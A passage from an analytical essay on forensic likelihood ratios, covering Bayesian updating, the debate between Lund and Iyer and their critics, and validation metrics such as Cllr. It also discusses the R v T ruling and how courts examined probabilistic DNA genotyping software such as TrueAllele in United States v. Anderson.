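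*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example closer to casework. An examiner's comparison of a bullet and a gun has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and police found the gun by searching a list of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired the bullet. The prior odds are therefore about 1 to 100,000, and the comparison raises the probability that this gun fired the bullet to only about 9 percent. The examiner can say that the marks are 10,000 times more probable if this gun fired the bullet than if another gun did. A prosecutor who says that this gun is 10,000 times more likely than not to have fired the bullet is wrongly giving the probability as 99.99 percent.

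The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the comparison is worthless because the gun is probably not the right one. The comparison still raised the probability that it is the right gun, which was about 0.001 percent beforehand. A little more evidence, such as the owner's presence in the same street, might be enough to settle whether it is.

### Whose ratio goes into Bayes' rule?

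Even if everyone understands the number correctly, there is a question about whether a juror should use it. Lund and Iyer are statisticians at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They point out that Bayes' rule describes how one person should update their own beliefs:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's likelihood ratio

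Many forensic scientists, they argue, have in effect replaced it with a hybrid:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

Lund and Iyer say that Bayesian decision theory does not support the second equation. The expert's ratio depends on which scenarios the expert considered, how they were weighted and which statistical model was used. The juror might have made other choices that were just as reasonable. Under the theory, no one has to adopt another person's judgments, even if that person has more training.

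A juror who followed the theory strictly would treat the expert's statement as new evidence and ask how likely the expert was to make it under each proposition. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, work through a case in which an examiner declares an identification. The juror has seen no test results and assumes only that the examiner declares an identification more often when it is true. If the juror treats every pair of rates that fits this assumption as equally plausible, the average rates of declaring an identification are 2/3 for true sources and 1/3 for false ones, so the juror's own ratio is 2. If the examiner then produces tests in which they declared an identification for 95 percent of true sources and 5 percent of false ones, the juror's ratio approaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, as the number of tests grows.

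Lund and Iyer accept that real jurors will not do this calculation. But it explains why an opponent should ask for test results: people have little reason to rely on an expert's confidence if they don't know how often such confidence is misplaced.

### One glass case, many defensible answers

Lund and Iyer also argue that an expert who does report a ratio should show how far it depends on choices that the data did not settle. They propose an assumptions lattice, a diagram that arranges sets of assumptions from the most restrictive to the least. For each set, the analyst calculates the ratio under many models that satisfy the assumptions and reports the range. The ranges widen as the assumptions loosen, and stacking them gives what they call an uncertainty pyramid.

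Their main example is a textbook glass case with ten measurements from a broken window and five from fragments found on a suspect. The calculation needs one curve for how the refractive index varies between windows and another for variation within a single window. They had data from 2,269 glass samples for the first curve and from 49 places on one window for the second. They counted a curve as plausible if it stayed inside a 95 percent confidence band around the data, using the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

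Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, an earlier version of the same paper, give the results as numbers. A textbook method, which fixes the within-window curve and changes only how much the between-window data are smoothed, gives ratios of 196, 184 and 72. Trying other curves gives much wider ranges:

| Assumed shape of variation within a window | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
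|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell-shaped) | 33 | 12,800 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 1.5 | 16,600 |
| Any continuous shape | 7.5 trillionths | 279,000 |

These figures exclude one deliberately odd between-window curve, which Lund and Iyer admit an analyst might find unrealistic. Including it lowers the first row's minimum to 17 and the second row's to 0.3, a value that slightly favors the defence.

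The bottom row does not fairly represent what experts disagree about, because forty-nine measurements leave a band wide enough to include many strange curves that no glass specialist would defend. Lund and Iyer say the numbers are only for illustration. The top row is harder to dismiss, because the ratio still varies by a factor of almost 400 even though the curves keep the conventional bell shape. The textbook's three figures do not show this variation because they all assume the same spread within a window.

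Lund and Iyer's other example uses software that scores the similarity of fingerprints. They simulated 10,000 fingers and made 100,000 comparisons between prints from different fingers, none of which scored above 36. For a score of 37, the data therefore put a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. Any single number for such a score depends on the shape assumed for the distribution of scores beyond the highest one observed. Lund and Iyer expect much less disagreement over a large DNA sample with few contributors, and think forensic scientists may be justified in reporting ratios in such cases.

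### The replies

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the argument a straw man. They agree that the hybrid equation is indefensible and that jurors must form their own ratio, but say that nobody recommended otherwise. In their account, the expert explains the ratio and the methods behind it, the other side cross-examines, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the figure. They also deny that a ratio has a "true value" that an expert's figure could deviate from, because a ratio describes a state of knowledge.

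Their claim that nobody recommended the hybrid is wrong. Bernard Robertson, who co-wrote the reply, had advised in a 1992 article that a paternity expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times." Lund and Iyer quote this and several similar passages. They also cite a 2018 article in which Colin Aitken and Anders Nordgaard defended a decision-maker's use of the expert's ratio as an excellent way to transfer information.

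Aitken and colleagues gave a different reply in 2018, as Lund and Iyer report. They relied on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good that the likelihood ratio is the only sensible measure of the value of evidence. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.8 under one proposition and 0.2 under the other. If we add an irrelevant fact, such as a fair coin landing heads, both probabilities halve, to 0.4 and 0.1. The value of the evidence should not change, and the ratio stays at 4, but the difference between the probabilities falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Only a measure that depends on the ratio alone is unaffected by irrelevant facts. Lund and Iyer accept this as an account of how one person should weigh evidence, but reply that it does not show whose probabilities a juror should use. They are right about that, because Good's argument works equally well for the expert's 0.8 and 0.2 and for a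 juror's 0.6 and 0.3.

Researchers disagree about what an expert owes the court. Lund and Iyer think that choosing one model from several that fit the data is a matter of preference, not expertise, so the expert should present the range of likelihood ratios those models produce. Gittelson and colleagues think that exploring the effect of assumptions is good practice and already normal, but that the court is entitled only to the best available assessment, not a perfect one. They add that the choice of model often accounts for a small part of the total variation. Morrison thinks a court deciding on admissibility needs to know whether the system performs well enough in tests under conditions like those of the case, not whether another model would give a different answer.

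The critics of Lund and Iyer also disagree with each other about ratios based on an expert's judgment. Gittelson and colleagues want experts to think in terms of the ratio even when they have no data to calculate it from. Morrison rejects ratios that rest entirely on untested judgment.

Morrison's position gives an opponent the most to work with, because both sides can examine test results. But it does not fully answer Lund and Iyer. Two systems that perform equally well on average can still give very different ratios for the same sample, as DNA programs have done, and a defendant has good reason to want to know the lower ratio.

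### A bound on misleading ratios

Proponents of very large ratios can point to a mathematical guarantee that writers usually credit to Alan Turing. If the model is right, someone who is not the source will produce a ratio of *k* or more with a probability of at most 1/*k*. To derive it, consider every possible result that would give a ratio of at least *k*. For each of these results, the definition of the ratio means that

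Pr(*E* | *Hd*) ≤ Pr(*E* | *Hp*) / *k*

Adding up both sides over all such results gives

Pr(LR ≥ *k* | *Hd*) ≤ (1/*k*) × Pr(LR ≥ *k* | *Hp*) ≤ 1/*k*

The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. At most one in 1,000 people who are not the source should therefore get a ratio of 1,000 or more, and at most one in 11.5 trillion should get a ratio of 11.5 trillion or more, the figure TrueAllele reported in Anderson's case.

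The bound is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it offers no protection if they are wrong. A program that models DNA degradation incorrectly could give large ratios to many innocent people without changing the bound. The bound also doesn't account for errors made before the data reached the program. Suppose that laboratory mix-ups would produce a huge false ratio for one innocent person in 10,000. A juror's probability of hearing such a ratio about an innocent defendant is then at least 1 in 10,000. The probability of hearing it about a guilty defendant is at most 1, so the report's likelihood ratio for the juror is at most 10,000, even if the program printed a figure in the trillions.

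An opponent can use the bound to test the model. In a study of 10,000 people known not to be the source, no more than about 100 should get a ratio of 100 or more. If 400 do, the model's ratios are too high. As with the error rate claimed in Anderson's case, no study could be large enough to check a ratio in the trillions.

### How to validate a system that produces ratios

A validation study for such a system uses pairs of samples, which Morrison says must represent the relevant population. The system should give high ratios to pairs from the same source and low ratios to pairs from different sources. A yes-or-no error rate is a poor summary, because a ratio of 2 for the wrong person counts the same as a ratio of a million.

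Specialists often use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed in 2006 for systems that recognize speakers:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

Lower is better. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 is useless, and it scores exactly 1 because log₂(2) = 1. The invented systems below have only three test pairs of each kind, far fewer than a real study needs:

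| System | Ratios for same-source pairs | Ratios for different-source pairs | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 10, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.1, 2 | 0.58 |
| B | 100, 10, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.1, 1,000 | 1.98 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.95 |

For system A, the penalties for the three same-source pairs are log₂(1.01) = 0.014, log₂(1.1) = 0.138 and log₂(3) = 1.585, which average 0.58. The different-source pairs have the same penalties, so Cllr is 0.58. System B differs only in one result, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for a different-source pair. The penalty for that pair is almost 10, which makes system B's Cllr worse than that of a system that provides no useful information.

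System C separates the two groups perfectly, since a cut-off at 3 would classify every pair correctly. It still scores badly because the pairs it gives a ratio of 2 always have different sources. Analysts can detect this problem by dividing Cllr into two parts. They rescale the ratios as favorably as possible without changing their order, then recalculate Cllr to measure how well the system separates the groups. The difference between the original Cllr and the new one measures poor calibration, which accounts for all of system C's 0.95.

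Cllr is an average over the test pairs, so an opponent should also ask for the individual results, especially the largest ratio the system gave to a pair from different sources.

The same kind of testing can give a likelihood ratio for a human examiner's conclusion. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* divides the share of same-source comparisons that receive a given conclusion by the share of different-source comparisons that receive it. The same calculation applies to "inconclusive", which may turn out to favor one side. The ratio holds only while examiners keep to the same standard. Thompson (2023) shows in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* that small changes in an examiner's threshold can greatly alter the value of the evidence. For example, an examiner who reports an identification in 95 percent of same-source comparisons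 and 5 percent of different-source comparisons might lower the threshold slightly after hearing that the suspect has confessed. If the rates become 98 and 14 percent, the likelihood ratio for an identification falls from 19 to 7.

### *R v T* and the use of words instead of numbers

In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed a murder conviction that rested partly on a shoe mark. The expert had told the jury that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that T's Nike trainers made the mark. The jury did not see the expert's notes, which contained the calculation behind that phrase. About a fifth of the shoes in the laboratory's records had the same sole pattern, which gave a factor of 5. The size gave a factor of 10, the wear 2 and the damage 1. The expert multiplied these to get 100, then looked up the matching phrase on a verbal scale.

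The court objected that the figures were too uncertain to use in a formula, and that the expert had not disclosed the calculation. It said that experts should not use Bayes' theorem and likelihood ratios for shoe marks, but only for DNA and perhaps other fields with a firm statistical base. It still allowed experts to give an opinion based on experience.

The complaint about disclosure was sound, because the defence had to know that the expert had used shoes in a police laboratory's records before it could argue about whether they were the right reference population. But the remedy makes this problem worse. An expert who says "moderate support" from experience must still have some idea of how common the shoe is, and no longer gives a figure that anyone could challenge. Forensic statisticians criticized the ruling on these grounds.

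European practice has instead moved toward likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommended in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. Under the guideline, examiners may use subjective probabilities and convert the resulting ratio into a phrase, but Lund and Iyer point out that one cannot multiply prior odds by a phrase. ISO 21043, an international forensic science standard whose parts on interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025, also adopts the likelihood ratio for opinions on the strength of evidence.

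The phrases examiners use to describe the strength of evidence can greatly overstate it. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face images for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the same person, although the calculated likelihood ratio was about 27. The ENFSI scale usually assigns that phrase to ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000, so a court that looked it up would overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of at least 370.

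Outside DNA, most American examiners still do not report ratios. Cole and Sola (2025), in *First impressions matter*, partly attribute this to a lack of usable software. Britain's Forensic Science Service developed a statistical model for fingerprints and was marketing it by the early 2000s, but the organization closed and the product disappeared. Researchers in Lausanne offered another model for free, but many practitioners found it too difficult. The US military's forensic laboratory produced a usable program, FRStat, and its examiners testified about the program's results. Cole and Sola also acknowledge the older explanations that examiners resist statistics and courts do not demand them.

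### What lay people make of a ratio

Experiments do not yet show one best way to present a ratio. In a 2014 study by Kristy Martire and colleagues, 404 students and online participants read a summary of a burglary trial. An expert gave either weak or strong evidence, expressed as a number, a phrase, a table or a visual scale. Participants who saw numbers changed their beliefs in the way closest to what the expert intended. They were also the least prone to the weak evidence effect, in which evidence that slightly favors the prosecution makes people think the defendant is less likely to be guilty.

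The weak evidence effect may be partly reasonable, though it is usually treated as a misunderstanding. A juror who hears only "weak support" might infer that the prosecution looked for something better and didn't find it. This would explain why a phrase is riskier than a number, since "weak", unlike "four times more probable", sounds like a criticism of the case.

The format of a conclusion may matter less when people see more of the evidence. *Current state: Assessing DNA results considering transfer* describes a study in which Bali and Martire gave lay people an entire expert report instead of a short extract. They found no significant difference between a likelihood ratio, a random match probability, a phrase and a categorical conclusion, although the review notes that earlier studies did find such differences. The null result does not show that people understood the ratio, because they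 might have misunderstood all four formats about equally.

A preregistered 2025 trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 participants information about a medical test both as odds and likelihood ratios and as natural frequencies, which are counts such as "9 out of 10 people". Participants found the ratios much harder to understand (median rating −15, compared with 19 for the counts), yet they judged the test to be more accurate when they saw the ratios (median 8, compared with −12). Jurors may not react to DNA evidence as these people did to a medical test, but the result supports Tribe's old worry that people may give mathematical evidence extra weight because they cannot follow it.

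## How do courts test DNA software whose code the defence cannot read?

A mixture of several people's DNA usually has far too many possible explanations to work through by hand. Laboratories therefore use probabilistic genotyping software, which models the mixture and reports a likelihood ratio for whether a particular person contributed to it. More than a dozen such programs exist. Some are open source, but Cybergenetics keeps the source code of its program, TrueAllele, as a trade secret. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), even the government crime laboratories that use TrueAllele do not get the code.

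### From peaks to a ratio

Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places in a person's DNA, called loci, where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. Each version of a locus is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so a person who inherits 12 repeats from one parent and 16 from the other has the genotype 12,16 at that locus. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine plots the result as a row of peaks. A peak's position gives the number of repeats, and its height roughly indicates how much of that allele the sample contained.

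The copying is imperfect, especially when the sample has only a few cells. An allele may fail to appear (drop-out) or a stray one may show up (drop-in). Copying also tends to produce stutter, a small false peak one repeat short of a real one, which can look like DNA from a minor contributor.

A program deals with this by considering every combination of genotypes that the contributors might have. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, give the general formula:

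LR = Σ *wⱼ* Pr(*Sⱼ* | *Hp*) / Σ *wⱼ* Pr(*Sⱼ* | *Hd*)

Here *Sⱼ* is one combination of genotypes, and its weight, *wⱼ*, is the probability of the measured peaks if that combination is correct. The other term is the probability of the combination under each side's proposition, which depends on how common the genotypes are.

Suppose a victim with genotype 12,14 and one unknown person contributed to a stain. The laboratory sees tall peaks at 12 and 14 and a short one at 16. Ignoring drop-out, the unknown person must have a 16, and the other allele could be 12, 14 or 16. The peak at 12 is slightly taller than the one at 14, so 12,16 fits best. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

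| Unknown person's genotype | Share of the population | Weight | Ratio for a suspect with this genotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,16 | 2% | 0.7 | 35 |
| 14,16 | 4% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 16,16 | 1% | 0.2 | 10 |

The bottom of the ratio is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.02. The top is the weight for the suspect's own genotype, so a suspect with 12,16 gets 0.7/0.02 = 35. Older "binary" methods only sorted genotypes into possible and impossible, so they would give all three suspects the same ratio, 1/0.07, or about 14. "Semi-continuous" programs add probabilities for drop-out and drop-in. "Continuous" programs such as TrueAllele, STRmix and EuroForMix also model peak heights.

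In a real mixture, the weights depend on things nobody knows, such as how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded. TrueAllele and STRmix handle this with a random sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program tries a set of values and genotypes, predicts the peaks they would produce and compares the prediction with the data. It then makes a small change and tries again, spending more time on combinations that fit well. The more time it spends on a combination, the more weight that combination gets. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same data give somewhat different answers.

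The program then combines the ratios from all the loci, in the simplest case by multiplying them, which is how the totals become so large. An average ratio of only 4.5 at each of 20 loci gives about 11.5 trillion, the figure in Anderson's case. Errors multiply too, so if a model overstated the ratio by 25 percent at each of 20 loci, the total would be about 87 times too high.

### What the analyst chooses

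An analyst chooses the number of contributors, the propositions and the population data, and may also set a threshold below which the program ignores peaks as possible noise.

These choices can matter more than the software. Gill and colleagues describe an exercise in which analysts applied the same program, LRmix, to the same mixture and got ratios from 2,600 to 320 trillion, mainly because they chose different settings. In an exercise with STRmix, the 176 responses for one sample were very consistent, falling between about 10²⁸ and 10²⁹. For a second, harder sample, nine of 173 responses wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had assumed one person too few, and the rest ranged from about 20,000 to 4 million.

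Gill and colleagues, who include developers of STRmix and EuroForMix, attribute this variation to people, not the software. That is a fair defence of the programs, but the number a defendant faces depends on both the analyst and the program. Reading the code would not show whether the analyst had counted the contributors correctly.

### How far do the programs agree?

Most comparisons find that continuous programs agree about which side the evidence favors but disagree about how strongly. Gill and colleagues discuss a study by Alladio and colleagues in which three continuous programs gave broadly similar results, with differences of up to three or four orders of magnitude (factors of 1,000 to 10,000). German researchers have also reported differences of four orders of magnitude between programs. A 2026 review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, reports closer agreement between STRmix and EuroForMix,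 whose likelihood ratios for mixtures generally differed by less than a factor of ten.

Researchers at NIST ran these two programs on 428 mixtures from PROVEDIt, a public collection of samples with known contributors. They gave both programs the same peaks, propositions and number of contributors. The programs were about equally good at separating contributors from non-contributors, but some of their likelihood ratios differed by a factor of 1,000 or more. *A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared STRmix and TrueAllele using 48 mixtures and 152 comparisons and found about 91 percent agreement. This is reassuring about the programs in general, but less useful to a defendant whose sample might be among the other 9 percent. Those cases are unlikely to be a random selection if faint and complex mixtures cause most of the disagreement.

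Two programs occasionally give opposite results for the same person. Gill and colleagues describe a test mixture for which EuroForMix gave a non-contributor a likelihood ratio between about 1,000 and 1 million, while STRmix gave about zero. The test's designers had built that person's profile from alleles in the mixture, so the situation would be rare in casework. But it resembles the case of an innocent relative, who shares many alleles with the real contributor.

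Some researchers suggest running several programs and reporting the lowest ratio if they all favour the same side, or calling the result inconclusive if they don't. Gill and colleagues object that a less powerful program could then override a better one. They would rather find out why the programs disagree.

### A drug package with two answers

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal drug case in California in which two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analyzed DNA from the same package. Both results supported the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for non-contribution, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

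Thompson compared the results locus by locus. He traced the difference to the programs' modeling parameters, their thresholds for counting peaks, and their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. He also blamed an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used to assign likelihood ratios at some loci. In his view, the programs depend on a "lattice of contestable assumptions". He argued that laboratories should validate them on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

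Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in a *Commentary on* Thompson's article, reply that the programs simply had different data. Mark Perlin founded Cybergenetics. TrueAllele used 210 peaks, but a threshold of 40 units of peak height left STRmix with only 24. They also deny that the procedure was ad hoc and say that a validation study supports it. To test their explanation, Cybergenetics reran STRmix at ten thresholds. Its poster *All mixed up* gives the results, some of which appear here as ratios in favor of non-contribution:

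| Peak height threshold | Peaks used by STRmix | Ratio for non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 24 | 14 |
| 30 | 29 | 740 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |
| 0 | 210 | Infinite |

Perlin and colleagues emphasize that STRmix's result at a threshold of 10 is close to TrueAllele's 1.2 million. The threshold does explain much of the gap, but the table does not show the programs converging as they use the same data. With all 210 peaks, STRmix treated the defendant's contribution as impossible, probably because a threshold of zero let in noise that laboratories normally use thresholds to keep out.

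The poster also shows variation in TrueAllele's own results that a reader could not see from the reported figure alone. It lists six results, one for each of the two inferred contributors in each of three runs, an original and two repeats. They range from about 9,000 to about 4 billion in favor of non-contribution. Some of this spread is expected because the two contributors are different people, but the results for the contributor with the larger estimated share still range from about 1.2 million to 4 billion.

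In this case the defence had asked for the tests and the prosecution hired Thompson to criticize TrueAllele, a reversal of the usual roles. There was no trial, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement. Cybergenetics describes another case in which the government tried to exclude a TrueAllele result that favored the defendant. The government's expert said that the program wrongly excluded 60 percent of true contributors who supplied between 1 and 5 percent of a mixture. Cybergenetics disputes this use of its validation data. These cases suggest that access to a program's workings would help either side challenge a result that goes against it.

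### What Anderson's lawyers received

Anderson asked for the source code so that his experts could look for faults. The Third Circuit held that the government could establish TrueAllele's reliability without providing the code, because the defence could test the program in other ways. Anderson's lawyers had access to the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, and the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson. They also had about 27,000 profiles from a university laboratory, records of testing, and a log of changes and bug fixes.

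This gave the defence much more than a number to examine. Anyone can look for false matches by running known samples through a program, without reading its code. The defence also had an expert who had already seen TrueAllele's code under a court's protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*. He had wanted more access than he got in that case, but at Anderson's hearing he identified no fault that could have changed a ratio. Anderson also did not ask for permission to use anything the order covered.

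Other parts of the court's reasoning are weaker. The court suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the readily accessible code of other programs, but correct code in one program cannot reveal a mistake in another. It also pointed to the prosecution's general duties of disclosure. Those duties cover material the prosecution team possesses, and the government may never have possessed Cybergenetics' code.

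The court also relied on results from five other programs. Cybergenetics had run the profiles through them, and each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. This is useful evidence against a fault specific to TrueAllele. But Cybergenetics was defending the TrueAllele result, the opinion does not give the five ratios, and an error in the profiles could affect every program that used them.

The government also identified 42 validation studies. Eight had passed peer review, and Perlin, the government's expert, had helped write seven of those. The Third Circuit left his authorship for cross-examination because the journals' reviewers were anonymous and independent. In *United States v. Anderson*, the trial judge, Matthew Brann (2023), had also noted that Virginia's state laboratory produced the eighth study without Cybergenetics. In another of the eight, Cybergenetics and a county laboratory in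 Cleveland each analyzed the data and got the same answers.

The peer reviewers had not seen the program or its code. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist who testified for Anderson, explained that reviewers do not assess whether software is reliable enough for court. Brann accepted that this might be true but treated publication as only one factor. That is legally reasonable, but it means peer review cannot make up for the missing code.

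Anderson's last argument was about whose acceptance of TrueAllele counts. His experts said that computer scientists and software engineers do not accept it. The Third Circuit considered only specialists in forensic DNA, partly because nearly all modern science uses software and the court saw no obvious limit to a rule that also counted software experts. That concern is legitimate, but the dispute was about whether the program correctly carries out its model. Forensic geneticists can judge the model and the test results, but few have the training to judge the software engineering.

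### What is 11.5 trillion times more likely?

The Third Circuit explains the likelihood ratio in several ways in its opinion, not all of them correct. It first says the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more likely to arise if Anderson contributed than if another Caucasian did. This matches the definition, because it compares the probability of the same evidence under two propositions.

The opinion then quotes Perlin's explanation that a match with Anderson is "11.5 trillion times more probable than a coincidental match". A juror would probably take this to mean that the odds are 11.5 trillion to one that the DNA is Anderson's, which transposes the conditional. The court also wrote that a "positive" ratio supports the prosecution's hypothesis, but a ratio of 0.001 is positive and strongly favours the defence. The court may have been thinking of the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive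 only when the ratio exceeds 1.

The court also borrowed a sentence from *Gissantaner* saying that, without considering any other evidence, it would be "unusual" if the DNA contained none from the defendant. This is a claim about the probability that he contributed, so it depends on the prior odds. If each of the 8 billion people on earth is equally likely to be the contributor beforehand, Anderson's likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion turns odds of 1 to 8 billion into about 1,400 to 1. The sentence is then true of him if the model is right. Gissantaner's ratio was 49 million, which gives odds of about 1 to 163, so on the same assumption the sentence was wrong in the case it came from. Other evidence would normally greatly reduce the number of possible contributors, but the sentence is about the DNA alone.

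### The source of the one in 146 trillion

Perlin gave the court an error rate of one in 146 trillion, which was calculated with a model rather than by counting errors. *Efficient construction of match strength distributions for uncertain multi-locus genotypes* (Perlin, 2018) explains how Cybergenetics calculates such figures.

TrueAllele infers how likely each genotype is for the unknown contributor, then divides that by how common the genotype is in the population. At one locus in Perlin's example, the program gives the genotype 10,11 a probability of 57.85 percent, and its population frequency is 14.28 percent, so the ratio is about 4.05. No other genotype at that locus scores higher, so the chance that a random person would score at least 4.05 is 14.28 percent. With two such loci, a person would need 10,11 at both to score 4.05 × 4.05, or about 16, and the chance of that is about 2 percent.

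Perlin's method extends this calculation across all the loci to give the probability that a random person would get a ratio at least as large as the suspect's. It assumes that the program inferred the contributor's genotype correctly, that the population figures are right and that the loci are independent. Like the 1/*k* bound, the result is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it is not an independent check on them.

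The trial judge, Brann, distinguished the one in 146 trillion figure from a general rate of false matches. He said it was not an error rate in the sense the law required, and relied on a validation study instead. The Third Circuit nevertheless included the figure in its discussion of TrueAllele's error rates, without mentioning that Brann had set it aside.

The validation study was Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014), *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, which used evidence from 72 criminal cases. For the error rate, the researchers compared 100 genotypes inferred from the evidence with 10,000 random reference profiles, making a million comparisons. The Third Circuit cites a false positive rate of 0.005 percent, or 50 in a million. Perlin testified that only one in a million gave a ratio between 100 and 10,000. (He expressed this as 0.00001 percent, but one in a million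 is 0.0001 percent.)

Even a million comparisons without an error would only support an error rate below about three in a million, by the rule of three. These comparisons also reused the same 100 genotypes, so they were not independent tests. Random profiles are also easy to exclude. If the program misread a mixture in a way that implicated the suspect's brother, comparing the result with 10,000 strangers would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

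### Courts that asked for more

American courts have mostly admitted TrueAllele. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports more than fifty rulings in TrueAllele's favor after a challenge, and says all nine appellate decisions on its reliability have upheld it. Appeals courts in New York, Nebraska and Pennsylvania have also rejected arguments that the source code was necessary.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors who wanted to use TrueAllele in a murder case to give the defence its source code and development records under a protective order, which limits who may see the material. A defendant has to show a particular need for the code, but does not have to identify a fault first. This avoids the main difficulty with *Anderson*. The court there faulted the defence for failing to connect its general worries about software errors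 to TrueAllele, but an expert can hardly find a faulty line in code without reading it.

The two rulings can be reconciled because *Pickett* concerned what a defendant may examine before the court decides whether the software is reliable, while *Anderson* concerned what the government must prove. A court could accept that test results are enough to admit a program's output and still order the company to show its code to the defence. The federal court in *Ellis* allowed such a review, which suggests that a trade secret can be protected without keeping the code from everyone.

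In *State v. Rochat* (2022), a New Jersey appeals court reversed a murder conviction because the state had not shown that scientists generally accepted the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had developed, or the laboratory's method for testing tiny amounts of DNA. In 2025 the trial judge in *State v. Caneiro*, another New Jersey murder case, excluded results from STRmix, which many American laboratories use.

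The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered STRmix in *United States v. Russell* (2024). By the Third Circuit's account, the trial judge had not held a hearing on reliability, and the Ninth Circuit found that this error was not harmless. The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on a 2021 draft report in which NIST expressed concern about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. The Third Circuit gave *Russell* little weight because Anderson had received a two-day hearing and because NIST had removed that passage from its final report.

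The final report, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), calls probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for these mixtures, but says its use in a particular case needs support from tests on known samples of similar complexity. It also found that the publicly accessible validation data were not detailed enough for outsiders to assess how reliable the programs are. The Third Circuit acknowledged this finding but said the law does not require external review.

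### Reading code, checking engineering and testing results

The argument for reading the code is that ordinary testing can miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. When a federal judge gave the defence access to FST's code in 2016, Nathaniel Adams, who later testified for Anderson, found that the program sometimes dropped a locus from the calculation, which its published descriptions had not mentioned. The results would still have looked plausible, so a user had no reason to suspect the omission. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected its results in 60 criminal cases.

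Code review is slow, however, and may find nothing important. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. A defence expert in *Anderson* cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, which would imply about 1,000 errors. But most programming errors are harmless, and the average cannot show that any of them changes a likelihood ratio. Reading the code would not have settled the disagreement over the California drug package either, because the known causes were thresholds and modeling choices rather than programming mistakes.

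Adams and Matthews also wanted independent verification and validation, which is standard practice for software in fields where failures are dangerous. A team separate from the developers checks whether the program meets written requirements, whether its design makes sense and whether the tests cover the ways it could fail. They told Brann that TrueAllele did not meet the standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. They were criticising how Cybergenetics had developed and checked the program, and did not identify a wrong result. The Third Circuit took no position on whether forensic software should meet those standards. For an opponent with limited money, this kind of review is more practical than reading the code in each case, because one competent team could do it once and publish the findings.

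Black-box testing ignores the code and checks the program's answers on samples with known contributors. It has produced the most evidence so far. In 2016 PCAST thought the published studies supported these programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. Since then, 31 laboratories have pooled tests of STRmix on 2,825 mixtures, and *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes the results as consistent across equipment and mixture ratios. In a study cited in *Gissantaner*, about 1 percent of 300,000 known non-contributors got a likelihood ratio that favored their inclusion. These tests check the whole calculation, so they can catch a bad model as well as a coding error, provided the error affects the samples tested.

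Butler and colleagues warn against applying such averages to a particular case, because so many features of a mixture affect the result. The Third Circuit did not ask for tests matched to Anderson's sample. It noted that one study covered mixtures of up to ten people, more complex than the one on the gun, but did not discuss what share of the DNA TrueAllele attributed to Anderson or how much DNA there was. Such a study does not necessarily show that the software is reliable for someone who contributed little of the DNA in a smaller mixture.

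Several laboratories offered to show the NIST researchers their validation data privately, but the researchers declined because this would only have replaced trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. They want laboratories to publish the data in a standard format. An opponent could then pick out the tests with the same number of contributors and similar amounts of DNA as the case sample, and count how often the program gave a high likelihood ratio to someone whose DNA was not in the test sample.

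## Is a machine's conclusion expert opinion, hearsay or an instrument reading?

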